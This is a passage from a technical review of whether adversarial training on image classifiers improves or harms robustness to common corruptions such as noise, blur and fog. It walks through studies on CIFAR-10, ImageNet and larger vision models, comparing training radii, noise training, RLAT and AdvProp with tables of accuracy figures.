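Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training also raised average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Rusak and colleagues made a similar comparison on ImageNet and found the opposite.

### Adversarial training on ImageNet

They took three networks that other groups had trained against attacks and compared each with an ordinary counterpart. Two were a ResNet-50 and a deeper ResNet-152, both trained with L-infinity adversarial training. The ResNet-152 also had an extra layer for removing noise from its internal activity. The third was an AlexNet trained with universal adversarial training, in which the attack has to find one perturbation that works on many images instead of a new one for each. The table gives the accuracy of the ordinary network, then that of the adversarially trained one.

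| Accuracy on ImageNet-C, in % | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | AlexNet (universal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 corruptions | 39.2 → 29.1 | 45.0 → 35.0 | 21.1 → 22.2 |
| Without the noise corruptions | 42.3 → 32.0 | 47.9 → 35.9 | 23.9 → 23.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 29.3 → 20.5 | 35.7 → 35.2 | 11.4 → 20.1 |
| Defocus blur | 38.7 → 21.4 | 45.1 → 22.1 | 18.0 → 13.1 |
| Fog | 45.8 → 5.8 | 49.1 → 4.6 | 18.1 → 4.3 |
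| Contrast | 39.1 → 7.8 | 42.8 → 9.3 | 14.7 → 4.8 |
| Pixelation | 44.8 → 53.4 | 50.5 → 54.1 | 28.2 → 42.3 |

Both ResNets lost about ten percentage points, and leaving out the noise corruptions made little difference. AlexNet's average barely moved because large gains and losses cancelled out. Its accuracy on Gaussian noise nearly doubled, while its accuracy on fog fell by three quarters.

The ResNet-50's result on Gaussian noise is the hardest for Ford and colleagues to explain. This network resisted small attacks far better than the ordinary one but did worse on noisy images, the opposite of what their half-space model predicts.

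Fog and contrast account for about half of the average loss in both ResNets, so they need a separate explanation. The remaining corruptions don't follow one pattern. For example, accuracy on JPEG compression rose by 2.9 points in the ResNet-50 and fell by 2.5 points in the ResNet-152. Rusak and colleagues used existing networks and did not vary the training radius, so their comparison can't show how much the results depend on it.

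### How much of the loss is lost clean accuracy

Adversarial training also lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on clean photographs, from 75.2% to 60.5%. A network that mislabels more clean images will usually mislabel more corrupted ones too, even if the corruption does no more harm than before. The main objection to the ImageNet result is therefore that this 15-point loss could account for most of the 10-point loss on ImageNet-C.

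Two simple ways of correcting for clean accuracy give different answers. Subtracting corrupted accuracy from clean accuracy, as in the relative corruption error of Hendrycks and Dietterich, makes the adversarially trained ResNet-50 look more robust, because it loses 31.4 points and the ordinary one loses 36.0. Dividing corrupted accuracy by clean accuracy makes it look less robust, because it keeps 48% of its clean accuracy and the ordinary network keeps 52%. Without fog and contrast, the adversarially trained network is slightly ahead by division as well, with 54% against 51%.

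Another check is to look at ordinary networks that also have low clean accuracy. The values below for VGG-11 and ResNet-18, two other convolutional networks, are derived from the corruption errors that Hendrycks and Dietterich published.

| Accuracy, in % | Clean | ImageNet-C | Fog | Pixelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 21 | 18 | 28 |
| VGG-11 | 69.0 | 26 | 31 | 23 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 33 | 36 | 43 |
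| ResNet-50 | 75.2 | 39 | 46 | 45 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 60.5 | 29 | 6 | 53 |

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 does better on ImageNet-C than VGG-11, which is considerably more accurate on clean images. Architecture complicates the comparison, since ResNet-18 also beats VGG-11 on ImageNet-C, by seven points, with almost the same clean accuracy. A fairer control would be an ordinary ResNet-50 with clean accuracy near 60%, which Rusak and colleagues did not test. Still, the drop from 39.2% to 29.1% is poor evidence that adversarial training damages robustness to corruptions in general.

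The adversarially trained ResNet-50's loss of clean accuracy can't explain its result on fog, though. AlexNet has the lowest clean accuracy in the table, but it labels three times as many foggy images correctly as that ResNet-50 does.

Rusak and colleagues also used MNIST-C, a corrupted version of the MNIST handwritten digits. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues had nearly the same clean accuracy as an ordinary one (98.5% against 99.1%), but its average accuracy on MNIST-C was only 75.6%, against 86.9%. On impulse noise, accuracy fell from 96% to 55%. Two other MNIST networks trained to resist attacks lost 5.7 and 2.8 points on MNIST-C, with almost no change in clean accuracy. Lower clean accuracy can't explain these results, so they are better evidence for separate properties than the ImageNet averages are, although digits are very simple images.

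### A direct test of independence

Laugros and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of robustness are independent. They trained ResNet-18 networks to sort ImageNet photographs into five broad groups (birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish), with 10,000 images in each. They measured robustness as accuracy on perturbed images divided by clean accuracy, so a score of 1 means that the perturbation doesn't reduce accuracy. This score partly accounts for lost clean accuracy.

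For common corruptions, they started with 17 perturbations and removed the harmless ones, such as JPEG compression, on which the ordinary network scored above 0.97. They kept only one type of noise and one type of blur, because the noises overlap with one another and so do the blurs. Ten perturbations remained: Gaussian noise, defocus blur, interference patterns, blocked areas, contrast loss, and changes in brightness, colour, position, rotation and vertical orientation.

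They then trained one network on all ten perturbations and four others on adversarial examples, each using a different attack. The table compares the ordinary network, the one trained on all ten perturbations and the one trained on PGD adversarial examples.

| Robustness score | Ordinary | All ten perturbations | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the ten | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
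| Blur | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Contrast loss | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| PGD attack with full access to the network | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

Training on all ten perturbations had no measurable effect on robustness to attacks, and training with PGD left the average over the ten perturbations unchanged. The other three adversarially trained networks also averaged 0.84 or 0.85. Laugros and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent. They suggest this may be because attacks are small and tailored to the network, whereas common perturbations can be severe but are not tailored to it.

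The individual scores don't fit that conclusion well. The PGD-trained network did almost as well on noise and blur as the network trained on them. Its average stayed the same because it did worse on contrast, brightness and translation. Noise and blur make up two of the 10 perturbations here, but seven of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. If the average had given them more weight, the same network would have looked more robust than the ordinary one. The two kinds of robustness are therefore related, but whether the relationship is positive or negative depends on the type of perturbation.

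Training on common corruptions raised the score for noise from 0.81 to 0.96 but left the score under PGD at almost zero. This looks like stronger evidence than the result in the other direction, but the attacks may have been too strong to detect a gain. Laugros and colleagues drew the L-infinity limit for each image at random, with a minimum of 0.005 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Even that minimum allows a change with an L2 length of up to 1.9 in a 224 × 224 photograph, about eight times the 0.23 in the earlier half-space example. Noise training could therefore move the errors several times further away and still leave them within the attack's range.

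### Noise training and weaker attacks

Rusak and colleagues used much weaker attacks and did find a gain. Their L-infinity limit was 0.001, about a quarter of the smallest step an 8-bit image file can store, and their L2 limit was 0.12. They fine-tuned a trained ResNet-50 on batches in which half the images had Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5. The table includes adversarial noise training, a variant they developed from this method.

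| Accuracy of ResNet-50, in % | Clean | ImageNet-C | L2 attack | L-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.2 | 39.2 | 41.1 | 18.1 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.3 | 49.4 | 49.0 | 28.1 |
| Adversarial noise training | 75.7 | 51.1 | 50.1 | 28.6 |
| Adversarial training | 60.5 | 29.1 | 58.1 | 58.5 |

Rusak and colleagues found that training with Gaussian noise improved the ImageNet-C score by about ten points without lowering clean accuracy. Some of that gain came from the benchmark's noise corruptions, but accuracy on the other twelve corruptions also rose, from 42.3% to 47.1%. Ford and colleagues had found a smaller improvement. Their noise training raised Inception v3's accuracy on the released ImageNet-C files from 38.8% to 42.7%, while Rusak and colleagues raised it from 41.6% to 50.2%. Ford and colleagues had trained their network from scratch and added noise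 to every image.

Noise training also raised accuracy under attack by eight to ten points, as expected from Ford and colleagues' argument, but this is small compared with the gain from adversarial training. Under the L-infinity attack, the noise-trained network keeps 37% of its clean accuracy and the adversarially trained one keeps 97%. The adversarially trained network, which resists attacks best, has the lowest score on ImageNet-C.

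Adversarial noise training looks for the most harmful kind of noise instead of the most harmful change to each image. It works as follows:

1. A small network called the generator turns random numbers into noise. It treats every pixel separately and has no access to the image, so it can't produce a pattern that suits one particular picture.
2. The noise is scaled to a fixed L2 length, about the same as that of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5.
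3. Training alternates between the generator, which learns to raise the classifier's average loss, and the classifier, which learns to lower it.
4. Half of each batch stays clean. Another 30% gets noise from the current generator, and 20% gets noise from saved earlier versions, so that the classifier keeps its resistance to them.
5. A new, untrained generator replaces the old one at regular intervals, which stops the search from settling on one type of noise.

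The noise this procedure finds is much more harmful than Gaussian noise. It changed the ordinary ResNet-50's label at a median length of 16, compared with 39 for Gaussian noise. Training against the procedure's noise raised the ImageNet-C score to 51.1%, or to 47.7% when the noise corruptions are excluded. Rusak and colleagues reached 52.6% by combining a version that lets neighbouring pixels vary together with training on photographs repainted in other visual styles.

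The most useful result for the view that the two kinds of robustness are separate is that this extra resistance to noise helped very little against attacks. The median length of Gaussian noise needed to change the label was 75 after Gaussian training and 137 after adversarial noise training. If the boundary were flat, as the half-space model assumes, the distance to the nearest error should have grown by a similar factor. Yet accuracy under the L2 attack rose only from 49.0% to 50.1%. This is not an entirely fair test of the half-space model, because noise of length 137 pushes many pixel values outside the valid range, and after clipping the noise is no longer Gaussian.

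Noise training helped more on MNIST, where training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy under an L-infinity attack of size 0.1 from 55.8% to 73.6%. The dataset as well as the training method therefore seems to affect how much resistance to noise carries over to attacks.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Both sides can also cite the failure of adversarial logit pairing, a form of adversarial training with an extra penalty. The penalty grows with the difference between a network's logits for a clean image and its logits for a perturbed copy. Logits are the raw scores the network computes for each class before converting them into probabilities. In 2018, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye showed that attacks could still get past the defence.

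Hendrycks and Dietterich nevertheless found that adversarial logit pairing helped with everyday changes. They tested it on Tiny ImageNet-P, a benchmark of short image sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame, for instance by sliding sideways one pixel at a time. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 with this method reduced the average flip probability (how often the predicted label changes between neighbouring frames) by 41%. A measure of how much the network's five most likely labels change fell by 40%.

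Someone who thinks the two kinds of robustness are separate can point out that the defence improved stability under everyday changes without protecting much against attacks. Ford and colleagues could reply that the training did use adversarial examples, and that even a broken defence may have moved the errors slightly further from the original inputs. Accounts of how badly the defence failed also differ. Hendrycks and Dietterich call its usefulness against attacks modest, while Rusak and colleagues write that it was later found not to increase adversarial robustness.

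The episode is fairly weak evidence for either side, partly because the published figures measure stability, not accuracy. A network that gives the same wrong label to every frame has a flip probability of zero. Rusak and colleagues cite the result as a gain on Tiny ImageNet-C, but Hendrycks and Dietterich give numbers only for the image sequences. The two measures can also diverge. When Hendrycks and Dietterich trained a ResNet-50 to give similar outputs for clean images and copies with weak uniform noise, the best version was slightly more stable on ImageNet-P than the original, but every version had a worse mean corruption error.

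### Networks trained on images from the web

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet. Many newer models are trained on far larger sets of web images, which gives them another way to become robust to corruptions. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested 58 vision models, including many of these newer ones, on a version of ImageNet-C with 16 broad classes. Average accuracy stayed near or above 60% and fell only slightly as the corruptions became more severe.

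Li and colleagues doubt that this shows an ability to handle unfamiliar damage, because the models may have been trained on similar images. In LAION, a large public collection of captioned web images, they easily found noise, blur, fog and compression like those in ImageNet-C. They therefore made six artificial distortions that rarely occur on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers made from image patches.

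One large model was first trained to match web images with their captions, a method known as CLIP, and then trained on ImageNet. It labelled 99.8% of clean images correctly but only 45.2% of the mosaics and 24.6% of the images with stickers. After further training on the same distortions, it scored 80.6% and 67.4%. Familiarity with a distortion clearly helps a lot, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the best models matched or beat the best human observers on the new distortions.

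If web training works mainly through familiarity with corruptions, it resembles an experiment by Laugros and colleagues, in which training a network on ten perturbations made it robust to common corruptions but left it with almost no robustness to PGD attacks. A web-trained model with high accuracy on ImageNet-C and almost none under attack would be the clearest current evidence that the two kinds of robustness are separate. Li and colleagues found high accuracy on ImageNet-C but did not test attacks.

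Other recent work suggests that web training alone gives limited protection against attacks. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) tested CLIP models on 13 image datasets and found that adversarially trained versions held up much better under attack, with some loss of clean accuracy. In *Double Visual Defense* (2025), adversarial fine-tuning lowered a CLIP model's accuracy on ObjectNet's household photographs by about 30 percentage points. The paper attributes the drop to the narrow range of images used for fine-tuning. If so, the choice of training data may also explain other losses that look like an effect of adversarial training.

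*An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) reports attacks on newer architectures, using ten ImageNet classes. PGD cut the accuracy of a large ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, from 100% to 8.4%. But this network was trained only on ImageNet, and the L-infinity limit was 0.1, about three times the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

They also tested ImageBind, a model that represents images, text, sound and other data in a common form. On adversarial images made with a ConvNeXt, the accuracy of a simple classifier that used ImageBind's output fell from 100% to 74.8%. An attacker with direct access to ImageBind could probably lower accuracy further, so this figure is weak evidence of its worst-case robustness. A proper test would measure corruption accuracy and accuracy under attack on the same web-trained model, using attacks weak enough that small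 gains would be detectable.

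## The case that the size of the training perturbation decides

Rusak and colleagues tested networks that other groups had trained to resist attacks as strongly as possible. Kireev and colleagues argue that using such networks explains much of the disagreement about adversarial training. The perturbation radius that gives the best protection against attacks is usually far too large for common corruptions, so they think a fair test has to tune the radius for corruptions first.

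### Accuracy at different radii

Researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with L-infinity adversarial training at several radii and tested each network on CIFAR-10-C. Ordinary training gave 74.5% accuracy (74.6% in the paper's tables). Adversarial training raised accuracy to 82.7% at a radius of 1/255 but lowered it to 73.8% at the usual 8/255.

L2 adversarial training did slightly better, reaching 83.4% at its best radius of 0.1. The table shows how Kireev and colleagues' results changed with the L2 radius, where zero means ordinary training.

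| Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, in % | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 corruptions | 74.6 | 78.2 | 81.9 | 83.4 | 82.9 | 79.4 | 73.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 85.1 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Impulse noise | 51.5 | 58.7 | 66.4 | 75.1 | 78.1 | 79.7 | 75.0 |
| JPEG compression | 79.3 | 86.0 | 89.9 | 90.2 | 89.9 | 86.7 | 81.5 |
| Frost | 80.6 | 84.4 | 87.5 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 79.7 | 71.5 |
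| Brightness | 93.3 | 93.2 | 93.0 | 92.0 | 90.2 | 85.4 | 79.0 |

The peak is broad, with every radius from 0.05 to 0.2 scoring within 1.5 points of the best. The commonly used L2 radius of 0.5 still beats ordinary training by almost five points. The best radius also differs between corruptions, from about 0.05 for frost to 0.5 for impulse noise.

Kireev and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy on corrupted images at large radii to the loss of clean accuracy. The brightness results fit this explanation. An ordinary network is nearly as accurate on brightened images as on clean ones, and accuracy on brightened images drops by 14 points at the largest radius.

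About two thirds of the overall gain at radius 0.1 comes from the three noise corruptions, where average accuracy rises from 53% to 82%. On the other twelve corruptions, it rises only from 80.1% to 83.8%, because large gains on frosted glass, pixelation and JPEG compression are partly offset by losses on fog and contrast.

The radius can't be the only factor. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training at 8/255 raised a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by 4.6 points, while Kireev and colleagues found a small loss at the same radius. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to Ford and colleagues' larger network and different training settings. If that is right, the radius at which adversarial training starts to do harm depends on the network. When Kireev and colleagues trained the larger architecture and tuned the radius, L2 adversarial training raised accuracy from 75.6% to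 85.5%.

They chose each radius by its score on the test corruptions, which could inflate the results. But choosing it on the benchmark's four extra corruptions gave the same test accuracy.

The gain nearly disappears on larger photographs. A radius sweep on all of ImageNet would have required too much computation, so Kireev and colleagues used ImageNet-100, which keeps every tenth class. Accuracy on its corrupted images rose from 47.5% with ordinary training to 47.7% with L-infinity training and 48.4% with L2 training, while clean accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the ordinary network's. L2 training was slightly worse than ordinary training at the mildest severity (70.1% against 70.9%) and better at the highest (27.9% against 25.4%). These results support the claim that a small radius avoids the harm that Rusak and colleagues found on ImageNet, but they are much weaker evidence that adversarial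 training improves robustness to corruptions there.

*Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2022) also compared publicly released ResNet-50s that were adversarially trained on ImageNet at different radii. The network trained at a radius of 0.1 had the best clean accuracy and the best robustness to corruptions, although larger radii gave more protection against attacks. The paper was mainly about adapting networks to new tasks, and it found that adversarial training did not help networks keep their robustness to corruptions after adaptation.

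### Calibration on corrupted images

A classifier gives each answer a confidence, and it is well calibrated if those confidences match how often it is right. Of the images it labels with 80% confidence, it should get about 80% right. Kireev and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error, which works as follows:

1. Sort the predictions into 15 bins by confidence.
2. In each bin, take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy.
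3. Average these differences, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it.

In symbols, with n_b of the N predictions in bin b:

expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy in b − average confidence in b|

They also measured the error after temperature rescaling, which divides all the logits by one constant. This makes a network more or less confident without changing its answers. They chose the constant using only clean images.

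| Calibration error on corrupted images, in % | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, rescaled | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-100, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.6 | 11.3 | 10.0 | 6.4 |
| L-infinity adversarial training | 10.8 | 6.5 | 12.4 | 10.9 |
| L2 adversarial training | 10.5 | 5.8 | 9.4 | 6.5 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training clearly improves calibration on corrupted images but loses about one point on clean ones. The ImageNet-100 results don't support the paper's claim of a general improvement. L-infinity training makes calibration worse there, and the small advantage of L2 training disappears after rescaling.

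Calibration error also kept falling on CIFAR-10 as the radius grew, even after accuracy started to drop. Kireev and colleagues expected this, because a classifier that gives all ten classes a probability of 10% is perfectly calibrated but no more accurate than chance. A lower calibration error is therefore an improvement only if accuracy holds up, as it does at small radii.

### How a tiny radius can help against large corruptions

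The best L2 radius for training perturbations on CIFAR-10 was 0.1, while the average L2 distance between corrupted and clean images ranged from 0.4 to 13, depending on the corruption and its severity. Most of the corrupted test images were therefore perturbed more than any image used in training.

For Gaussian noise, the half-space model explains how this can work:

1. Suppose that the nearest error is 0.13 from a clean image. Noise with σ = 0.1 then causes an error about 10% of the time.
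2. Suppose that adversarial training at radius 0.1 moves this boundary out by the same amount, to 0.23.
3. The noise is still about 5.5 long, but its movement towards the boundary has a standard deviation of only 0.1. It now crosses the boundary about 1% of the time.

In this example, training on perturbations 55 times shorter than the noise removes nine tenths of the errors on noisy inputs. The training radius only has to be large compared with the distance the noise moves an input towards the decision boundary, which is a tiny part of the noise's total length.

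Kireev and colleagues suggest that a similar mechanism applies to the other corruptions, though they acknowledge that these are more complicated than Gaussian noise. For this to hold, blur or compression would have to move images mostly along the decision boundary, as random noise does. Nothing guarantees this, and accuracy on fog and contrast falls even at a training radius of 0.01. Robustness to attacks doesn't extend in the same way, because an attacker directs the whole perturbation toward the boundary.

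They also tested whether gradient regularisation could explain the gain more simply. This method penalises a network when small pixel changes would alter its loss a lot, and at very small radii adversarial training has nearly the same effect. Training with this penalty, tuned in the same way, reached only 78.3% on CIFAR-10-C and gave less than half the gain of L2 adversarial training. The network therefore has to perform well across the ball, not only very close to the image.

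*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to keep the radius small. It analyzes simplified data in which each class adds a signal of fixed strength to the input. Once the radius exceeds that strength, no classifier can be more than trivially robust to attacks, so the paper recommends a radius well below it. The result concerns attacks, not corruptions, but it shows why the best radius should depend on the data.

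### Overfitting to one noise level

Ordinary noise training did worse than adversarial training in Kireev and colleagues' experiments, although it should also work if moving the boundary is what helps. Their explanation is that noise training lowers only the average loss on a sphere of radius σ√n around each image, so a network can still do badly inside the sphere, while adversarial training covers a whole ball, including the clean image at its centre.

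To test whether this happens in practice, Kireev and colleagues added noise with σ between 0 and 0.1 to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and plotted the average loss of several networks. A network trained with σ = 0.05 on every image had its lowest loss at a noise level just below 0.05. Its loss was higher with stronger noise, as one would expect, but also with weaker noise. The network had overfitted to one noise strength, an effect they call σ-overfitting. The adversarially trained network did not show this effect.

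Adding noise to only half the images in each batch, as Rusak and colleagues had done, fixes this. It keeps the loss low at the centre of the sphere as well as on its surface.

| Accuracy, in % | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.1 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
| Noise on every image | 92.5 | 80.5 | 86.4 | 46.7 |
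| Noise on half of each batch | 93.2 | 85.0 | 83.8 | 55.2 |
| L2 adversarial training | 93.6 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 48.4 |

Kireev and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet-100 with noise added to every image. The weakest noise they tried, σ = 0.001, worked best, but the network still did slightly worse than with ordinary training, by 0.8 points. They attribute this to σ-overfitting, but the noise was only about a quarter of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, so the difference may be ordinary variation between training runs. The evidence for σ-overfitting is better at higher noise levels, where their plots show that it is severe when every image has noise. Adding noise to half of each batch reduced the overfitting but did not remove it, as the loss at σ = 0.2 was still about 1.6 times the loss at σ = 0.45.

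The corrected version of noise training, which adds noise to only half of each batch, beats L2 adversarial training by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10-C and by almost seven on ImageNet-100. The paper's claim that adversarial training does better than Gaussian noise is therefore true only of the version with noise on every image. Kireev and colleagues show the noise results for illustration only, because the benchmark itself contains Gaussian noise and two similar corruptions. This objection is fair, but adversarial training does no better on the twelve CIFAR-10 corruptions that are not noise, where it scores 83.8% and noise on half of each batch scores 83.9%.

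The claim about the radius still holds. Adversarial training with a small radius improves on ordinary training without adding any random noise, and on CIFAR-10 it matches the best simple noise method on corruptions other than noise. The difference between a worst case and an average explains why one kind of noise training fails, but it doesn't give adversarial training a lasting advantage.

Training on noise may not always improve robustness to other corruptions. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), vision transformers fine-tuned on noisy images showed little or no change in performance on blurred ones, and fine-tuning on blurred images helped little with noisy ones. Each fine-tuning set had only 10,000 images, all with the same corruption, so the result is stronger evidence about narrow fine-tuning than about noise training in general.

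### Measuring perturbations by perceptual distance

L2 training did better than L-infinity training on both datasets, so Kireev and colleagues asked whether a better distance measure than L2 would help more. L2 distance is a poor guide to how much harm a corruption does. The strongest fog and the strongest brightness change are both at an L2 distance of more than 10 from the clean image, but fog does far more harm. For elastic stretching, the average distance shrinks from 7.4 to 4.8 as the severity increases.

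Their alternative is learned perceptual image patch similarity, or LPIPS. It runs two images through a trained network and compares the activations, the numbers that the network computes at each layer:

d(x, x′)² = Σ α_l · ‖φ_l(x) − φ_l(x′)‖²

Here φ_l(x) stands for the activations at layer l, and the weights α_l come from human judgements about which images look more alike. For every category of corruption in CIFAR-10-C except noise, this distance followed an ordinary network's error rate more closely than L2 distance did.

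Training against the worst image within a given LPIPS distance is expensive, because there is no simple formula for pulling an image back inside the limit. An earlier method, Fast PAT, approximates the search with ten steps. Kireev and colleagues found a shortcut, which they call relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT):

1. Run the clean image through the network that is being trained, and compute how changes to the activations at several layers would affect the loss.
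2. At each of these layers, shift the activations by a fixed length in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Run the image through again with all the shifts in place, and update the weights to lower the loss.

The method is "relaxed" because there may be no image that would produce the shifted activations. The relaxation lets it use only one attack step. Training on CIFAR-10 took 1.8 hours, compared with 1.3 for ordinary adversarial training and 9.4 for Fast PAT.

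Kireev and colleagues then combined RLAT with several data augmentation methods. AugMix blends randomly edited copies of an image, and can also penalize the network when its predictions for different versions disagree. DeepAugment distorts photographs by passing them through another network. The table gives accuracy on corrupted images without RLAT, then with it.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C, in % | ImageNet-100-C, in % |
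|---|---|---|
| No other augmentation | 74.6 → 84.1 | 47.5 → 48.8 |
| DeepAugment | 85.3 → 87.8 | – |
| AugMix | 86.6 → 88.5 | 52.3 → 54.8 |
| AugMix with penalty | 88.6 → 89.6 | 59.3 → 61.1 |
| Photographs repainted in other styles | – | 53.7 → 54.3 |
| Adversarial noise training | – | 57.7 → 58.3 |

RLAT helped in every combination, so adversarial training seems to add something that these augmentations lack. But the augmentations account for most of the gain, and each of them alone beats RLAT alone.

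The perceptual distance itself contributes little. When combined with AugMix, plain L2 adversarial training reached 88.3% and RLAT reached 88.5%. Adding the penalty raised these to 89.0% and 89.6%. Three runs of RLAT without augmentation had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so the smaller difference could easily be chance.

### AdvProp and separate normalisation

Another way to limit the harm from adversarial training is to keep clean images in every batch. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) proposed one such method, AdvProp, in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. They wanted to make networks more accurate, not to defend them against attacks.

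Their method changes batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales a network's activations using the mean and variance of the current batch. Adversarial images produce different activations from clean ones, so in a mixed batch the shared mean and variance fit neither group well. AdvProp therefore keeps two sets of normalisation layers:

1. Attack a batch of clean images with PGD, using the auxiliary normalisation layers.
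2. Compute the loss on the clean images with the main layers and the loss on the adversarial images with the auxiliary layers.
3. Add the two losses and update the weights, which both groups share apart from the normalisation layers.
4. After training, discard the auxiliary layers.

Xie and colleagues tested AdvProp on EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks from the small B0 to the large B7. The table gives the networks' mean corruption error on ImageNet-C, where lower is better. The middle column is for networks trained on the same mix of images as AdvProp but with a single set of normalisation layers.

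| mCE, in % | Ordinary training | Mixed, shared layers | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 70.7 | – | 66.2 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 60.7 | – | 58.6 |
| EfficientNet-B6 | 60.6 | 55.8 | 53.6 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 59.4 | 56.0 | 52.9 |

AdvProp improved every network in the family, by 2.1 to 7.0 points. (The paper's introduction gives a gain of 9.0 points for B7, but its results show 6.5.) This was the first good evidence that adversarial images can help on the full ImageNet-C benchmark. Mixed training with shared normalisation layers gave B7 about half of the gain, so separate normalisation isn't essential.

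The radius matters here too. Xie and colleagues used L-infinity radii from 1/255 to 4/255, whereas the earlier ImageNet studies they cite used 16/255 and found only harm. The smallest network had its best clean accuracy at 1/255 and the largest at 4/255. This is consistent with larger networks tolerating larger radii, as is the difference between the results of Ford and colleagues and those of Kireev and colleagues at 8/255.

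Architecture also matters. Mixed training with shared layers raised B7's clean accuracy by 0.6 points but lowered it for every ResNet that Xie and colleagues tried, by as much as 3.2 points for ResNet-50. With AdvProp, ResNet-50 instead gained 0.4 points. *Fast AdvProp* (2022), which re-implemented the method to use less compute, reports gains for ResNet-50 of 0.8 points on clean images and 6.5 on ImageNet-C.

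Kireev and colleagues consider AdvProp's extra machinery unnecessary. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, AdvProp reached 82.9% accuracy on corrupted images, about the same as plain L-infinity training (82.7%) and slightly below L2 training (83.4%), and took up to 50% longer to train. But the noise corruptions strongly affect those averages. On the other twelve corruptions, AdvProp averages 84.8%, a point above L2 training, because it keeps nearly all of the ordinary network's accuracy on fog. Its clean accuracy, 94.7%, is also the closest to that of ordinary training.

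AdvProp's ImageNet-C scores are unremarkable by current standards. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) reports an mCE of 53.2% for the smallest ConvNeXt and 38.8% for the largest, which had extra training images. None of the ConvNeXt networks used adversarial training. Better architectures and ordinary training recipes have thus brought larger gains than adversarial images did.

### Larger networks and datasets

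If large networks handle adversarial training better, a large enough network might lose no corruption accuracy from it. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct test, evaluating 55 ImageNet models under both attacks and distribution shifts. Liu, Dong and colleagues used an L-infinity radius of 4/255 for all the networks they adversarially trained themselves. The table converts their ImageNet-C scores to mCE. Pre-training here means ordinary training on ImageNet-21K, a larger set of 14 million images, before training on ImageNet.

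| mCE, in % | Ordinary training | With pre-training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | – | 84.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 69.3 | – | 75.6 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 49.5 | 43.7 | 63.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 46.8 | 40.4 | 61.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 44.6 | 36.3 | 59.3 |
| ViT-S (vision transformer) | 68.0 | 52.9 | 72.2 |
| ViT-B (vision transformer) | 65.7 | 42.5 | 63.4 |

Using a larger model does not by itself prevent adversarial training from reducing robustness to common corruptions. ConvNeXt-L has about four times as many parameters (adjustable weights) as ConvNeXt-S, but adversarial training raises the mCE of both by 14 to 15 points. ViT-B is an exception. Its score improves slightly after adversarial training, but its ordinary version is weak, and pre-training improved that version by 23 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that, for a given architecture, there is a trade-off between robustness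 to attacks and robustness to natural changes.

Lost clean accuracy may again explain much of this. Adversarial training lowered ConvNeXt-L's clean accuracy from 84.3% to 78.1%, almost exactly that of an ordinary ResNet-152. The adversarially trained model's mCE is still ten points lower than the ResNet's. The comparison is rough because ConvNeXt-L is a much newer architecture, but it gives no sign that adversarial training did any damage beyond lowering clean accuracy.

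Later work has reduced the loss of clean accuracy. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, started from networks that already classified clean images well, used heavy data augmentation and trained for longer. At a radius of 4/255, this raised the clean accuracy of a small ConvNeXt from 64.0% to 72.4% and its accuracy under attack from 37.1% to 48.6%. With ordinary training, the same design reaches 82.1% on clean images.

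Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, went much further and trained a vision transformer with one billion parameters on more than a billion captioned web images. To reduce the computation, they did most of the training on small images with a two-step attack and finished on larger images with a three-step attack. The network kept 71.0% accuracy under L-infinity attacks of 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record. Its clean accuracy was 83.9%, according to the figures the team released with the model. This almost equals the accuracy of the ordinary ConvNeXt-L, although the largest ordinary ConvNeXt reaches 87.8% with far less data.

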